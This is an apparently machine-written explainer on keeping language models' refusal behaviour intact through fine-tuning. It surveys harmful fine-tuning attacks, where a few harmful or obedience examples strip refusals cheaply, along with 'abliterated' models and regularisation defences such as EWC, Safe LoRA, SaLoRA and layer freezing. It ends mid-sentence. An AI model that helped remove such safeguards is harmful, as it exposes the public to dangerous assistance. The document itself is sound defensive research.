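# Regularising Language Models to Keep Safety Behaviour Through Fine-Tuning and Unlearning

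## Why does further training remove safety behaviour?

Regularisation means adding a term to a machine learning model's training objective that penalises some kinds of change. It was first used to keep models from fitting the noise in their data. Researchers now also use it to try to preserve safeguards in language models. A developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests or to lose dangerous knowledge, and the safeguard weakens when somebody trains the model further. Sometimes that person wants to remove the safeguard, but often they only want a better assistant for their business, and nobody checks afterwards whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

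### From a chat model to a customer's assistant

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Billions of numbers called weights determine these probabilities. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts a set of example texts. The usual loss adds up the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, so a token with probability 1 adds nothing and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Each training step computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction.

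Suppose a developer has a chat model that refuses to help with fraud. Refusal training produced that behaviour. The developer paired requests for help with fraud with polite refusals, trained the model to predict the refusals, and then usually added a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the answers human raters preferred. An insurance company now wants an assistant for its customers. It collects a thousand or so real questions with good answers and continues the training on those. This is fine-tuning, further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the task as finding the change Δθ to the original weights θ that minimises

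−Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ),

where uᵢ is a customer's question, aᵢ the answer the company wants and sᵢ the standing instructions at the top of the conversation. Fraud appears nowhere in this sum. A change that leaves the refusals alone and a change that wrecks them score the same if they fit the insurance answers equally well.

The company can let training alter every weight, or it can use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices whose products are added to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a LoRA of rank 16 trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This reduces the memory and compute that training needs, and it limits the change to the matrix to at most 16 directions.

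A developer may not want to rely on refusal, since a model that refuses to explain how to forge a document may still contain the explanation. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge. It uses a forget set, such as texts on forgery, and a retain set of ordinary material on which the model should perform as before. Further training can bring unlearned knowledge back, just as it can undo refusals.

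Before the insurance company starts fine-tuning, somebody can also save a frozen copy of the chat model, called the reference model. Comparing the fine-tuned model with this copy shows how far its weights, predictions or internal activations have drifted.

### The first demonstrations

Qi and colleagues ran the experiment in 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They had the weights of the Llama model, but could fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo only through OpenAI's paid service. They wrote 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories taken from the two companies' usage policies, and had GPT-4 grade the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that got a 5.

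| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples that teach obedience, with no harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (general instructions and answers) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (the same kind of data) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

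Training on the ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents, and for Llama-2 it took five gradient steps. The last two rows are the worrying ones for an honest customer, because Alpaca and Dolly are public datasets of everyday tasks and the experimenters followed the recommended settings. The damage generally grew with a higher learning rate (larger steps) or smaller batches. The experimenters suggested two possible causes of the damage from benign data, forgetting and a tension between being helpful and being harmless, but tested neither. They also named regularised fine-tuning as a possible remedy but did not try it.

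### Benign fine-tuning in 2026

Newer models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in three states: as released, after extra training on 256 safety examples, and after extra training on about 10,000 refusals. After either kind of extra training, the models answered none of the harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned every weight on 100 Alpaca examples. The share of harmful requests answered rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for the released Llama, from 0% to 85.7% for the version trained on 256 safety examples, and from 0% to 59.6% for the version trained on about 10,000 refusals. The Qwen models ended between 63.6% and 72.4%. A rate of zero before fine-tuning therefore predicted very little about the rate afterwards, and the models trained on 256 safety examples did worse than the released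 ones.

The training was harsh, with five passes over the data at the learning rate that the 2023 study had used as its aggressive setting. It damaged general ability as well as refusals. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the released Llama fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, while Qwen lost under five points. The paper describes the loss of general ability as mild, which is hard to reconcile with Llama's result.

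In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied the case of a provider fine-tuning a model on a customer's harmless data. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, mostly with LoRA, on 1,600 examples each. In 84 of the 138, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. The effect depended heavily on the data. Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models, by a median of 22 points, and Dolly did so in 18 of 21. Medical exam questions and school mathematics (GSM8K) mostly had little effect on refusal, though GSM8K weakened it by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. Runs that used the same setup but a different random seed differed by up to 26 points.

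Training on mathematics does not always preserve safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after LoRA training on GSM8K, although the same model kept its refusals after training on that dataset in the larger study. Differences in the training runs probably explain this, and a provider cannot safely assume from its subject alone that a dataset is harmless.

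### Forgetting, shallow training and conflict

The oldest explanation is forgetting. Neural networks that learn a new task often lose an old one, because both tasks use the same weights and nothing in the new data preserves the old task. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveys evidence of this kind. Researchers fine-tuned an aligned Llama-2 on a mix of film-review sentiment data and harmful examples. As the share of harmful examples rose, the model's loss on the original refusal data increased, and its internal activations on that data moved further from their original values. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) summarises a related view, that aligned models revert towards the distribution they learned in pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training.

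A higher loss on refusals, however, shows only that the model has become less likely to refuse. It may have lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, or it may still draw the distinction and answer anyway. Cao and colleagues designed their study to test which of these happens. On each aligned model they fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations and sorts requests into harmful and harmless, then applied it unchanged to every fine-tuned version. At the last token of the request, the probe separated the two classes as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer begins, the probe kept a median of 38% of its original separation where refusal had weakened, against 87% where refusal had survived. The activations for harmful requests had moved towards the harmless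 side, and had moved furthest for the requests the model went on to answer.

That is strong evidence that the models did not lose the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, at least for benign data and models of this size. However, part of the probe's near-perfect score came from the harmful and harmless requests having different origins. On requests from unfamiliar sources, the probe kept a median of 84% of its separation where refusal had weakened. A probe can also detect information that the model doesn't use. The repair experiments of Guo and colleagues also suggest that the distinction survives fine-tuning. Ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to 0% after the 100-example fine-tuning, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. A model that had lost the distinction altogether could hardly relearn it from ten examples, although it might have learned to refuse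 nearly everything instead.

If the knowledge survives, the weak point must lie between recognising a request and answering it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) located it in the opening words of the answer, because most of what safety training had added was a tendency to start with a refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made the base model, which had no safety training, start its answers with a short refusal phrase, its harmfulness rate dropped from 68.6% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase.

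The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. The loss allows training to push this product close to zero by lowering only the first factor, which leaves the model as likely as before to continue a harmful answer once it has begun. Ordinary safety data never correct this, because people do not write answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces such answers during reinforcement learning.

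This kind of safeguard is also quick to remove. An aligned model gives a very low probability to a compliant opening, so a fine-tuning example that contains one produces a large loss, and therefore a large gradient, at the first few tokens. In the 2024 experiments, the rate of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps on harmful data, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. When the experimenters kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to the reference model's during the same kind of attack, the final rate was 4.6% instead of 88.9%. This intervention is better evidence than the correlation because it changed only the suspected cause.

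Guo and colleagues give a newer version of this account. They propose that safety training teaches the model to connect its representation of harm to a refusal, and that fine-tuning leaves the representation intact but damages the connection near the output. They measured Fisher information, which is how strongly a model's predictions respond to small changes in its weights. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, the sensitivity of refusals to weights in one part of the last layer had risen 11.2 times, compared with about 1.2 times for science questions. Copying the last layer's activations from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing.

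Neither measurement establishes where in the network the damage occurs. The last layer's state is converted almost directly into token probabilities, so copying it nearly copies the answer, wherever the damage began. The Fisher estimate uses gradients on refusal texts, which grow whenever refusals become less probable, whatever the cause. Cao and colleagues saw the change by the middle of the network in five of their eight models, and that finding should carry more weight than either measurement when choosing which layers to protect.

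The remaining explanation is direct conflict, in which some new examples push the weights in a direction that undoes refusals. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, selected benign examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's representations or gradients. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on them raised harmful answers from under 20% to over 70%, more than an openly harmful dataset of the same size did. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) isolates the conflict further by pairing harmless answers with harmless requests that the aligned model wrongly refuses. It examines when learning to answer these requests also leads the model to answer harmful ones.

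Guo and colleagues tested whether such examples are necessary by fine-tuning Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. Under one way of ranking the data, harmful answers reached 53% to 55%, compared with 63% to 76% for random examples on the same models, or 83% for the version with 256 safety examples. Under another ranking, the low-conflict set was worse than random in one case, at 70.6% against 63.4%. They conclude that conflict affects the severity of the damage but is not the primary cause. This rules out a few bad examples doing all the damage, but nearly every example could still conflict mildly with safety, since even the lowest-ranked Alpaca items train the model to start answering whatever it is asked. On that reading, conflict and shallow training are parts of the same explanation, because the insurance company's thousand helpful answers all change how the model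 begins its responses, which is where the safeguard mostly lies.

### What a penalty can hold fixed

A regulariser adds a penalty to the company's loss on the insurance answers. The penalty grows as the model departs from the reference model in some chosen respect, and a coefficient sets how strongly it counts relative to the original loss. Setting the coefficient to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning, while at a very high value the model barely changes and learns nothing about insurance. Different methods measure the departure by the distance between old and new weights, the KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions, or the displacement of internal activations.

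The phrase "norm constraint" can mean two things in this field. A norm can be a rule of conduct or a value that the model must keep satisfying, such as "do not help with fraud". In mathematics, a norm is a measure of size, and a norm constraint limits how large something may be, such as the length of the change Δθ. Developers care about the rule, but no training program can evaluate it across every way someone might ask for help with fraud. Because a program can measure the size of a change, developers often bound that and hope the rule survives. *RefusalGuard* preserves the geometry of the activations that mediate refusal, and the 2024 study by Qi and colleagues holds the first few token probabilities in place, both as stand-ins for the behaviour.

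The size of a change to a model is an unreliable proxy for the loss of safety behaviour. Six gradient steps, a small change by most standards, were enough to remove Llama-2's refusals. Large changes can also be harmless. In the study by Cao and colleagues, the activations just before the answer moved by a median of 0.84 times the distance between the harmful and harmless classes, even in models that kept refusing. The direction of a change matters more than its size, and a bound on total size does not restrict direction.

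LoRA has the same gap in practice, since it limits the rank of the change but has no term for behaviour. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the released Llama answered 2.4% of harmful requests after LoRA training on 100 Alpaca examples and 44.8% after training on 5,000. Even a penalty that kept a model identical to its reference would preserve any unsafe behaviour the reference already had. Ministral-8B, one of the eight chat models in the 138-run study, complied with 24.3% of harmful requests before any fine-tuning.

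### Who runs the training

In the insurance example, the company might send its data to the developer, who runs the fine-tuning and hosts the result. Huang and colleagues define this setting as one where customers choose the data, which may be harmful by design or by accident, and only the provider controls the training algorithm and its settings. The provider wants the fine-tuned model to stay safe while performing about as well on the customer's task as it would without the defence. Providers do not usually repeat the whole safety training after each job, because it costs too much per customer and can make the model worse at the customer's task. This makes a penalty during fine-tuning attractive, and the customer cannot switch it off.

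A stranger who has downloaded the weights is in a different position. The penalty is a line in a training program. It leaves nothing behind in the weights that would force the next person to include it, and the stranger can write the loss without it, choose any data and any learning rate, and try again as often as they like. The 2023 experiments understate this freedom, since Qi and colleagues assumed default training algorithms throughout so that their results would also apply to closed models. Against a stranger, a safeguard has to be a property of the released weights themselves, one that makes removal slow or costly whatever loss the stranger picks. (A hospital that downloads the same weights and wants to keep the refusals can of course add the penalty itself. It is then in the provider's position, and the provider's methods are open to it.)

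Developers also cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that once weights are public, others can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody monitors them. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). These are models whose weights someone has edited to remove the ability to refuse. The figures count uploads, not use, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* notes that models stripped of their safeguards can perform measurably worse than the originals.

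## How do limits on weight changes protect safety behaviour?

The provider in the insurance example wants the best assistant it can train without weakening the refusals. In mathematical terms this is a constrained optimisation problem:

minimise L_task(θ) subject to L_safe(θ) ≤ ε.

Here L_task is the loss on the insurance answers, L_safe is a loss on safety data such as harmful requests paired with refusals, and ε is the highest safety loss the provider will accept. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses the problem in this form. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) poses a similar problem, in which fine-tuning must improve performance on the task while preserving the model's existing behaviour on harmful prompts. Methods that limit weight changes approximate this problem, and they differ mainly in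 what they substitute for L_safe.

### Turning the threshold into a penalty

Ordinary training lowers a single number and cannot hold a second one below a threshold. The usual way round this is to relax the constraint, which means adding the safety loss to the task loss with a weight λ:

minimise L_task(θ) + λ L_safe(θ).

The safety loss is multiplied by a weight, λ, so a change that raises the safety loss by one unit reduces the total loss only if it lowers the task loss by more than λ.

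With a penalty instead of a constraint, the provider can no longer set the threshold directly, because a given λ does not correspond to a fixed level of safety loss. If both losses are convex (bowl-shaped), some λ reproduces the constrained solution, but finding it takes trial runs, and the right value changes with the customer's data. Language models' losses are not convex, so some good compromises between the two losses may not minimise the penalised loss for any value of λ.

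One remedy is to adjust λ during training. Each step adds a small multiple of L_safe − ε to λ, which is never allowed to fall below zero, so the penalty grows when L_safe is above ε and shrinks when it is below. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) uses this procedure to repair steering vectors, which developers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Fixed penalty weights would have needed tuning by hand for every vector and still would not have enforced a set tolerance. Adjusting λ does not guarantee success in a non-convex problem either, since training may end at a poor solution or slightly outside the tolerance.

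*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, objects that theory guarantees the adaptive procedure only on average, and that developers cannot average the weights of a large model to obtain that guarantee. It proposes a penalty of λ multiplied by max(0, L_safe − ε), with λ fixed, which stays at zero until L_safe exceeds the threshold ε. The constraint still covers only the expected harm over many answers, so a model can satisfy it and give some very harmful ones.

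Chen and colleagues worked out what the simple penalty can achieve. Under their assumptions, the gap between the fine-tuned model and ideal safety behaviour has one part that shrinks in proportion to 1/λ, and other parts that depend on how far the provider's safety data differ from the data behind the original safety training. Raising λ does nothing about the mismatch. The cost to the task is at most

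λ Σₓ D(x) · KL(safe answers to x ‖ task answers to x),

where D(x) is the frequency of prompt x in the safety data and the sum covers only prompts that occur in both datasets. Insurance questions and requests for help with fraud hardly overlap, so by this bound safety should cost the insurance company almost nothing. However, the theorem assumes a model flexible enough to learn both sets of answers perfectly, which leaves out any competition between them for the same weights.

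The accompanying experiments on Llama-2-7B agree with the bounds but provide little evidence about refusals. Chen and colleagues used Orca, a set of general instructions answered by GPT-4, as the "safety" data, and they measured losses, not harmful answers.

### Staying close to the aligned weights

A provider may have no suitable safety data, or may not want to process them at every training step. It can use the distance from the aligned weights θ* instead:

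L_task(θ) + (α/2) Σᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

This penalty is called L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point". The name comes from transfer learning, the reuse of a trained network for a new task. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, pointed out that weight decay, the standard penalty for image classifiers, pulls every weight towards zero and so away from what the network has already learned. They penalised distance from the starting weights instead, and recommended this as the baseline for fine-tuning. In Bayesian terms, the penalty corresponds to a prior belief that good weights lie near the old ones, with the same uncertainty about every weight.

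A provider needs only the reference model to limit how far the weights move. If the safety loss near the aligned weights rises by at most S per unit of distance, keeping the model within distance r of them limits the rise to S × r. But S has to be large enough for the direction in which safety loss rises fastest, and the distance limit then restricts harmless directions just as much. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, penalising distance kept the alignment loss low but left a larger task loss than penalising the loss on alignment data did.

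### Elastic weight consolidation

A better penalty would be strict about the weights that refusals depend on and lenient about the others. For a small change Δ = θ − θ*, a Taylor expansion gives the safety loss as

L_safe(θ* + Δ) ≈ L_safe(θ*) + Σᵢ gᵢΔᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ HᵢⱼΔᵢΔⱼ.

The slopes gᵢ are close to zero if safety training ended near a minimum, so the damage depends on the curvatures Hᵢⱼ. A model with seven billion weights has about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ of these. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) keeps only the diagonal, one number per weight, and uses the Fisher information Fᵢ to estimate it:

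L_task(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

If every Fᵢ is equal, this is L2-SP again.

EWC comes from continual learning, in which a network learns tasks one after another without access to the earlier data. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived it from Bayes' rule. What the network learned from task A becomes the prior for task B. They approximated this prior with a bell curve centred on the old weights, narrow for weights that mattered to A and wide for the rest. They called the method "elastic" because the penalty acts like springs of different stiffness. They tested it on handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. An equal penalty on every weight reduced forgetting but stopped the network from learning the next task properly, whereas EWC reduced forgetting and still let the network learn new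 tasks. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, again found that EWC led to much less forgetting than unpenalised training, with slightly slower learning of new tasks. Both digit experiments used small networks, not language models.

To apply EWC to a safeguard, the provider treats refusal as task A. It collects m harmful prompts xₖ, lets the aligned model answer each one, and computes

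Fᵢ = (1/m) Σₖ (∂ log p(yₖ | xₖ; θ*) / ∂θᵢ)²,

where yₖ is the model's own answer. The squaring has to come before the averaging, because positive and negative gradients would otherwise cancel. The provider does this once before fine-tuning and stores one extra number per weight alongside the reference model. It does not need the original safety training data, but its choice of prompts decides what the penalty protects. A set made up entirely of fraud requests may assign little stiffness to weights that matter only for refusing to help with weapons. The estimate can also be too low for a model that refuses with near certainty, because its gradients on those refusals are tiny, and the quadratic approximation holds only close to θ*.

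### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has just two weights, both at 0 after safety training. The insurance data would be best served by (2, 2), and the task loss is

½[(w₁ − 2)² + (w₂ − 2)²].

The safety loss has curvature 10 in the first weight and 0.1 in the second:

½(10w₁² + 0.1w₂²).

| Training | Final weights | Task loss | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the aligned model) | (0, 0) | 4 | 0 |
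| No penalty | (2, 2) | 0 | 20.2 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | (0.18, 1.82) | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| Plain distance penalty, tuned to the same task loss | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.67 | 2.53 |

With EWC, each weight settles at 2/(1 + Fᵢ), where the pull of the task equals the pull of the penalty on that weight. That is 2/11 for the first weight and 2/1.1 for the second. The plain penalty treats both weights the same, so they move by the same amount, which leaves more than seven times the safety loss for the same task performance. To match EWC's safety loss of 0.33 with the plain penalty, the provider would have to accept a task loss of 3.04, not much better than the 4 before training.

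EWC also moves the model further from the aligned weights than the plain penalty does (a distance of 1.83 compared with 1.00), but the EWC model is safer here.

In this example, relaxing the constraint also cost the provider direct control over the safety loss. To keep that loss to at most 0.1, it would need λ of about 4.8, which it could find only by calculation or trial. If the next customer's data pulled towards (4, 4) instead of (2, 2), keeping λ = 1 would give a safety loss of 1.32, four times as high as before.

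If someone downloads the EWC model and continues training it on the same task without the penalty, its weights end up at (2, 2), where the safety loss is 20.2.

### Fisher penalties for LoRA

AlignGuard-LoRA applies the EWC idea to ΔW, the update that LoRA adds to a weight matrix. Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, compute a Fisher matrix F and take the m directions in which it is largest. They then split the update into a part that lies along those directions, ΔW_A, which they call alignment-critical, and a remainder ΔW_T, which they assign to the task. The training loss becomes

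L_task + λ_A ‖F^½ ΔW_A‖² + λ_T ‖H^½ ΔW_T‖² + λ_NC · (overlap between ΔW_A and ΔW_T).

The λ_A term is an EWC-style penalty restricted to the sensitive directions. The λ_T term stabilises the task part, with H as an optional weighting. The overlap term combines two measures of interference between the two parts, one comparing them coordinate by coordinate and the other comparing their overall directions.

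The weak point is the Fisher matrix. Das and colleagues compute it from the gradients of the task loss, so it identifies the directions that matter most for the customer's task, which may not be the ones refusals depend on. In the two-weight example, the task loss is equally curved in both weights, so a task-based Fisher penalty would penalise changes to both equally and do no better than plain distance. Das and colleagues report that even small updates along the high-Fisher directions damaged refusals, which supports their choice for the model they tested. But a Fisher matrix computed on refusals would more directly identify what needs protecting.

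Their main result is a reduction in "alignment drift" of up to 50% compared with standard fine-tuning, while average scores on language-understanding tasks stayed close to those of full fine-tuning. They measured drift with DriftCheck, their own set of 5,000 harmless and 5,000 harmful one-line prompts, which they had also used to test which directions matter. The safety comparison covers one Llama 3 model, and the result is sensitive to the penalty weights and to m. They also report a better fit to a curve predicting forgetting (an error of 0.31 instead of 0.48 on scientific articles). This shows only that the forgetting was more predictable, although they present it as a sign that the model forgets less.

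### Projecting the update

A penalty allows a dangerous weight change if the task gains enough from it, whereas a hard limit rules the change out regardless of the gain. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) imposes a hard limit after fine-tuning, with no further training and no safety data. For each layer, it subtracts the base model's weights from the aligned model's to get V, the change made by chat and safety training. It then multiplies the LoRA update by a matrix built from V. This is meant to keep only the part of the update that lies in the alignment directions. If the similarity in direction between the result and the original update falls below a threshold, the result replaces the original in that layer.

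In the most realistic test, Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples. They counted an answer to a harmful request as a failure if it contained no refusal phrase. Ordinary LoRA raised the summarisation score (word overlap with a reference summary) from 34% to 50.7%, but it also raised the failure rate from 3.0% to 45.5%. Safe LoRA changed seven layers, about 11% of those with LoRA updates, and gave a summarisation score of 49.8% and a failure rate of 8.8%. It had a smaller effect on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where it changed about 35% of the layers and reduced the failure rate from 20.6% to 10.3%. Adding safety examples to the training data worked slightly better on that model, with a failure rate of 8.5%.

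Hsu and colleagues also tested Safe LoRA on Llama-2 fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples alone. It lowered the model's harmfulness score from 4.66 to 1.055 on a scale of 1 to 5, and raised its conversation score from 4.54 to 6.34 out of 10, close to the original model's 1.058 and 6.31. This test shows less than the previous one, though its results look more impressive, because the projection was applied to every LoRA layer and deleting the update altogether would have given nearly the same scores.

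The mathematics raises a similar doubt. When V is square and invertible, the exact projection, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, equals the identity matrix and leaves the update unchanged. The main experiments use a faster substitute, VVᵀ divided by the overall size of V, which isn't a true projection. It favours the directions that alignment changed most, but it also rescales the whole update, so some of the safety gain may come from shrinking the update in the selected layers. The summarisation result shows that the choice of layers has some value, but it doesn't show that the direction V is specific to safety.

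Safe LoRA also requires the base model's weights and a well-chosen threshold. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which used Safe LoRA as a baseline on Llama and Qwen models, had to search thresholds between 0.1 and 1.0. *CSULoRA* (2026) replaces the all-or-nothing projection with a graded one that shrinks each part of the update according to its overlap with the alignment directions. It acknowledges that the difference between the aligned and base models is only a proxy, which may be noisy, incomplete or mixed with learning unrelated to safety.

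*SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) applies its limit during training and does not need the base model. The method runs about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers through the aligned model and records each layer's outputs. It then finds the 32 strongest output directions, U, and multiplies the LoRA update by I − UUᵀ. Whatever the customer's data, the update cannot change the layer's output along those directions for a given input, though the input itself can change because earlier layers are also being trained. Because this restriction makes training harder, SaLoRA also starts the LoRA matrices from values suited to the task. Without that step, it learned the task less well than ordinary LoRA.

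The table gives the share of unsafe answers to harmful prompts before and after fine-tuning on Alpaca, all with LoRA rank 16.

| Model | Before | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 0.0% | 23.7% | 15.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-chat-13B | 0.0% | 15.7% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-Instruct-8B | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.5% | 2.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 47.8% | 82.5% | 63.0% | 31.7% |

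On commonsense questions, SaLoRA averaged 62.9%, compared with 59.2% for LoRA at the same rank. Preparation took about seven minutes, and training took three hours. These are good results for accidental damage, but Li and colleagues did not train on harmful data, and they took the prompts for finding U and for testing from the same collection, AdvBench. The Mistral figure is also odd for a method meant to preserve behaviour, because the fine-tuned model was safer than the original. Li and colleagues suggest that the safety features grew stronger relative to others, but they do not test this.

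Safe LoRA and SaLoRA restrict the fine-tuning update in nearly opposite ways. Safe LoRA keeps the part along directions associated with alignment, while SaLoRA removes the part along directions associated with refusing. Both reduced harmful answers, which is a reason to doubt that either has isolated what makes the model behave safely.

### Are there separate safety weights?

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) provide the strongest evidence for a separate set of safety weights in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They scored every weight in two Llama-2 chat models by how much removing it would change the loss on refusals, then did the same for ordinary instructions. They selected the weights that scored high for safety but not for general use. Removing these weights, about 3% of the total, raised the success rate of harmful requests from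 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on general tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before.

Excluding weights that matter for general use was essential. When Wei and colleagues skipped this step and removed the weights with the highest safety scores, accuracy fell to about 35%. The weights that matter most for refusing also support much of the model's general ability, and only a small share of them is specific to safety.

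The training method may also affect how separate a safeguard is from the rest of the model. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compared the directions that safety training changed with the main directions of the model's existing weights. On a similarity scale where 0 means no overlap, safety training with LoRA mostly scored below 0.1, while safety training that updated all the weights generally scored above 0.4.

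In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption behind projection methods on five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion parameters. They ranked the directions in which alignment had changed each model's weights, then fine-tuned the aligned models separately on mathematics problems and on harmful examples. When they kept only the part of each update in the top alignment directions, more of the mathematical gain survived than when they kept an equally large part in random directions, but so did more of the harm. Any change in these directions seems to have a large effect on behaviour, good or bad.

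They also tried the reverse on models trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data. As they removed more of the top alignment directions from the update, both harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell. Accuracy fell faster than when they removed random directions. In the aligned models, the updates from mathematics and from harmful data overlapped more with each other than either did with the alignment update.

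This is good evidence against the kind of subspace Safe LoRA relies on, though the models were small and the harmful data barely affected some of them. One Qwen model's average harm score rose only from 1.55 to 2.09 out of 5, so a selective effect would be hard to detect. Ponkshe and colleagues tested only linear subspaces, so their result does not contradict Wei and colleagues' finding about 3% of individual weights.

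### Freezing the weights that matter

Whether safety-specific weights exist matters less to a provider than whether fine-tuning can remove refusals without changing them. Freezing those weights tests this directly. It is the extreme case of EWC, with an infinite penalty on changing some weights and no penalty on changing the others. Freezing works well in the two-weight example. With the first weight frozen at 0, training reaches (0, 2), where the task loss is 2 and the safety loss is only 0.2.

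Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest safety scores in Llama-2-7B-chat and fine-tuned the rest on Alpaca. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded after this fine-tuning.

| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

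Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples removed most refusals even with two thirds of the weights frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original mechanism. A small change to the two-weight example shows how that could happen. If the safety loss depends on the sum of the weights, say 5(w₁ + w₂)², and the first weight is frozen, training can still move the second to 2, which makes the safety loss 20.

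Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested the same idea on whole layers of six newer models, with harmful training data. To find where refusal could be recovered, they copied the aligned model's activations into the damaged model one layer at a time. In each model, refusals returned sharply at a particular depth. They then froze every layer up to that depth, 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, and repeated the training. After training on 100 harmful examples, all six models refused at most 3% of harmful requests, down from more than 90%. In Llama, the depth at which refusals could be recovered moved from layer 15 to layers 27 and 28, above the frozen layers. In four other models, they froze the bands of "safety layers" that an earlier method, SPPFT, had identified. Those models refused between 0 and 19% of harmful requests, no better than when the same number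 of layers was frozen elsewhere.

Counting only refusals underestimates how much safety behaviour the freezing preserved. A separate safety classifier rated fewer answers unsafe in all six models, and in OLMo-2-13B the unsafe share dropped from around 90% to between 23% and 63%. Many of the additional safe answers contained a legal or ethical warning rather than an outright refusal.

Freezing was more useful against small amounts of harmful data. Llama-3.1-8B kept its refusals after training on ten harmful examples but had lost them by 25. Lee and colleagues also mixed harmful examples into ordinary task data. When 5% of the examples were harmful, the partly frozen model still learned the task and refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests. At 15%, it refused only 8% to 14%. A provider could reasonably use freezing to protect a customer who has overlooked a few bad examples, but a customer who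 wants to remove the refusals can do so by adding more.

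## How do penalties on outputs and representations work?

The insurance company and its provider care about a model's weights only because they determine what the model writes. Two models with very different weights can give the same answers, and in the two-weight example the model whose weights had moved further was the safer one. Instead of comparing weights, the provider can run the fine-tuned model and the reference model on the same text and penalise differences between their predictions or internal activations.

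### The KL penalty

Let p be the reference model's probabilities for what comes next and q the fine-tuned model's. The KL divergence from the fine-tuned model to the reference is

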